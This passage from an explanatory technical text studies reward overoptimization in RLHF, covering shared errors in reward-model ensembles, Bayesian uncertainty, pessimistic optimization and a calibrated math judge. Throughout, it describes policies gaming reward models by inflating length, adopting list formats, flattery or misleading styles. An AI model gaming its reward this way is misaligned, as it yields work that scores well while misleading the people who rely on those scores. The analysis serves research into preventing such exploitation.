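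Suppose each member's error has variance 1, with 0.8 shared by all members and 0.2 specific to that member. The error of the five-member mean has a variance of 0.8 + 0.2/5 = 0.84, but the disagreement between members reflects only the 0.2. Someone who assumes independent errors would put the variance of the mean's error at 0.2/5 = 0.04 and multiply the mean scores by 0.96 instead of the correct 0.54. For the best of 1,000 responses, they would predict a true value of 4.2, but the expected true value is 2.4. A single reward model with the correct discount would do almost as well, at 2.3.

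Shared errors also make it harder to check a choice with a second model. If each option has two independent, unbiased estimates, we can use one to choose an option and the other to predict its value, and the second estimate won't be too high on average. Reward models with the same pretraining don't meet this condition. Eisenstein and colleagues found that such models rated each other's top-ranked responses higher than reward models with different pretraining did.

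Some errors appeared in every ensemble. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After reinforcement learning, the share rose to about 50% for the ensemble with different pretraining and for three of its five members. Summaries doubled in length, although preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones. When the reward measured factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid false statements.

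Ensembles that need less compute usually share even more between members. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used one reward model with three output layers. This model performed about as well under PPO as three full reward models and needed one pass over the data instead of three. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a finding that giving each member its own small set of weight changes throughout the network works better than giving it only its own output layer. These methods make larger ensembles practical, but all members still start from one pretrained model.

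### Distributions over the reward model's weights

An approximate Bayesian reward model uses a distribution over its weights rather than the single best setting. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) lists the Bayesian reward models of Yang and colleagues (2024) among several attempts to represent uncertainty after the failures of single reward models and ensembles. MAVRL instead trains an encoder to output a variance for each reward.

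The simplest version keeps the network's features h(x, y) fixed and is Bayesian only about the output layer, whose score is w · h. A common approximation for the posterior over w is a Gaussian centered at the best-fitting weights. Its precision, the inverse of its covariance matrix Σ, is the prior precision plus the sum over training pairs of

p(1 − p) · Δh Δhᵀ

where Δh is the difference between the two responses' features and p is the predicted probability of the annotator's choice. The difference in score between two new responses then has the variance Δhᵀ Σ Δh. This is large if the responses differ in a way that the training pairs didn't.

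Suppose there are two features, quality and flattery, and the prior for each weight is N(0, 1). In 400 training pairs, the responses differ by 1 in quality and not at all in flattery, and p is close to 0.5. The precision of the quality weight is 1 + 400 · 0.25 = 101, so its variance is about 0.01. The variance of the flattery weight is still 1. If a new response exceeds another by 3 in flattery, the variance of the difference in score is 9, which correctly marks that difference as very uncertain.

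But if the network has no feature for flattery and registers it as 3 extra points of quality, the variance is only 9/101 ≈ 0.09, so the wrong score looks reliable. The variance calculation is exact given the features, but it cannot account for errors in them.

### Pessimism over a set of reward models

Instead of penalizing uncertain responses one at a time, developers can require the policy to do well under every plausible reward model. Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, choose a set of reward models r_i and maximize

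min over i of (E_π[r_i] − E_ref[r_i]) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Subtracting the reference policy's average score cancels the arbitrary constants. The minimum applies to the policy's average improvement, so one model's low score for a response doesn't by itself rule that response out.

The guarantee is of little use if no member of the set is close to the true reward. But if the set is too broad, almost any change will score worse under some member, so the policy will stay close to the reference.

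Fisch and colleagues state that the solution is always the optimal policy for one member of the set, the one closest to the reference policy. This is true if the set includes every weighted average of its members, but not for a list of separate models. Suppose the reference policy produces two responses equally often, and one reward model scores them 1 and −1 while another scores them −1 and 1. The optimal policy for either model is worse than the reference according to the other, so the best pessimistic choice is to leave the reference policy unchanged.

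In practice, they train the policy so that the difference in τ log(π/π_ref) between two responses matches the difference in the scores a reward model gives them. They also penalize KL(π_ref ‖ π). When there are several reward models, they train on each batch with the one that the policy already matches best.

They tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using a reward model as the source of the true reward. They used its labels to build training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. Their ensemble had five members, trained on subsets in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the time.

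When the longer summary won at most half the time, every method that learned from reward-model scores did significantly better than DPO and its variant IPO, and the pessimistic ensemble was generally the best. When longer summaries won more than 60% of the time, learning from a single reward model worked best. The experiment measured the final reward rather than how it changed during optimization, so it doesn't show how much pessimism reduces overoptimization.

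The ensemble probably worked because some of its members had a length bias opposite to that of the training data, and the policy often matched those members best. Fisch and colleagues knew which bias to vary because they had created it. An ensemble of checkpoints from one training run gave no improvement.

### Uncertainty estimates can fail on the same inputs

All these methods estimate uncertainty from networks trained on much the same data as the scores, so a response that gets a wrong score may also get a wrong uncertainty estimate. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles tend to give good estimates near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses but to underestimate uncertainty far from the training data. They suspect that a policy can move to regions where every ensemble member extrapolates in the same wrong way. They also suspect that Monte Carlo dropout, which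 estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of a network, may have the same weakness.

Training a policy on a score penalized for uncertainty makes it more likely that the score and the uncertainty estimate will both be wrong for the same response, because the policy is rewarded for any response with a high score and a low uncertainty estimate. These damaging cases can be very rare in ordinary data, as adversarial inputs to inference networks can be.

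A penalty that catches most errors may only delay the problem. In the earlier example with three kinds of response, 0.1% of the reference policy's responses were overrated. If a penalty removes 99% of these, overrated responses still make up 0.001% of the total. Best-of-n then needs 100 times as many responses to find one equally often, which adds log 100 = 4.6 nats of KL divergence. Under KL-penalized training, the overrated responses originally had enough weight to make up for their rarity once τ fell to 0.87. With 99% of them removed, τ has to fall to 0.52. The best-of-n experiments of Coste and colleagues ended at 8.4 nats, so we can't tell from them whether a penalty prevents the problem or delays it beyond that point.

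### A judge that stayed calibrated for 100 steps

Agnihotri and Kapoor tested whether a judge's probabilities remain accurate while a policy trains on them. Their judge is a language model with about 26 billion parameters, built by their company, FuturixAI. It reads a math problem and a solution and returns the probability p that the final answer is correct, in one forward pass and without seeing the reference answer. They average p over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect" and then adjust it:

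reward = sigmoid(a · log(p / (1 − p)) + b)

They fitted a and b on 1,024 labeled solutions from four other language models, then kept both values fixed. The fit gave a = 1.04 and b = −0.56, which changes a probability of 0.50 to 0.36.

The researchers trained the policy, Qwen3-1.7B, for 100 steps on problems from the MATH dataset, with 256 solutions per step. Because these problems have known answers, they could check all 25,600 solutions. They measured calibration error by sorting the solutions into ten groups by predicted probability and averaging the differences between each group's mean prediction and its share of correct answers. The error was 0.074 for their judge and 0.141 for a judge that used the same underlying model's ordinary next-token probabilities. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout training, so there was no sign that the policy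 was exploiting the judge.

The mean squared difference between the probabilities and the outcomes, which also penalizes uninformative predictions, was 0.077 for their judge and 0.106 for the other. Training with their judge raised accuracy on 500 held-out problems from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% using the answer key as the reward and 75.5% using the other judge. The difference between the policies trained with the two judges was not statistically significant, so better calibration didn't clearly produce a better policy.

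This is evidence against the claim that uncertainty estimates always fail under optimization, but the conditions were favorable. The judge was about 15 times as large as the policy, and the answers were either right or wrong. Training lasted only 100 steps, compared with more than 700 for Liu, Yu and colleagues, and used 3,200 prompts, fewer than the 5,584 problems in the training set. There was also only one training run per reward.

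Calibration was worse on difficult problems. In a separate run of 50 steps on 1,758 problems that the policy mostly failed, the judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were correct. The judge still ranked correct answers above incorrect ones 89% of the time, and accuracy on the held-out problems rose by 1.9 points.

A wrong prior could explain much of this. In the data used to fit a and b, 36% of the solutions were correct. If that share falls to 17% and nothing else changes, Bayes' rule lowers the log-odds by about 1.0, which turns a probability of 0.50 into 0.27. The judge's probabilities did not include this correction. The same explanation fits the main run, where the policy was more accurate than the models in the calibration data and the judge's probabilities were slightly too low.

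Missing information is harder to correct. When the judge gave a program an unadjusted probability above 0.9, the program was correct only 74% of the time. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute this to the judge reading the code without running it, so it can miss a case that fails a hidden test. Refitting a and b on 100 labeled programs reduced the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090, but this doesn't help the judge tell which programs contain the hidden error.

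A judge can also be calibrated on average and still make errors that optimization would later exploit. Suppose that, among responses the judge rates 80% likely to be correct, nine in ten are ordinary and are correct 85% of the time, while the rest use a misleading style and are correct 35% of the time. Overall, 80% are correct, so the judge is perfectly calibrated on this group. If the policy adopts the misleading style for all its responses, the judge will still predict 80%, but only 35% will be correct. Detecting the change would require labels for the policy's new responses.
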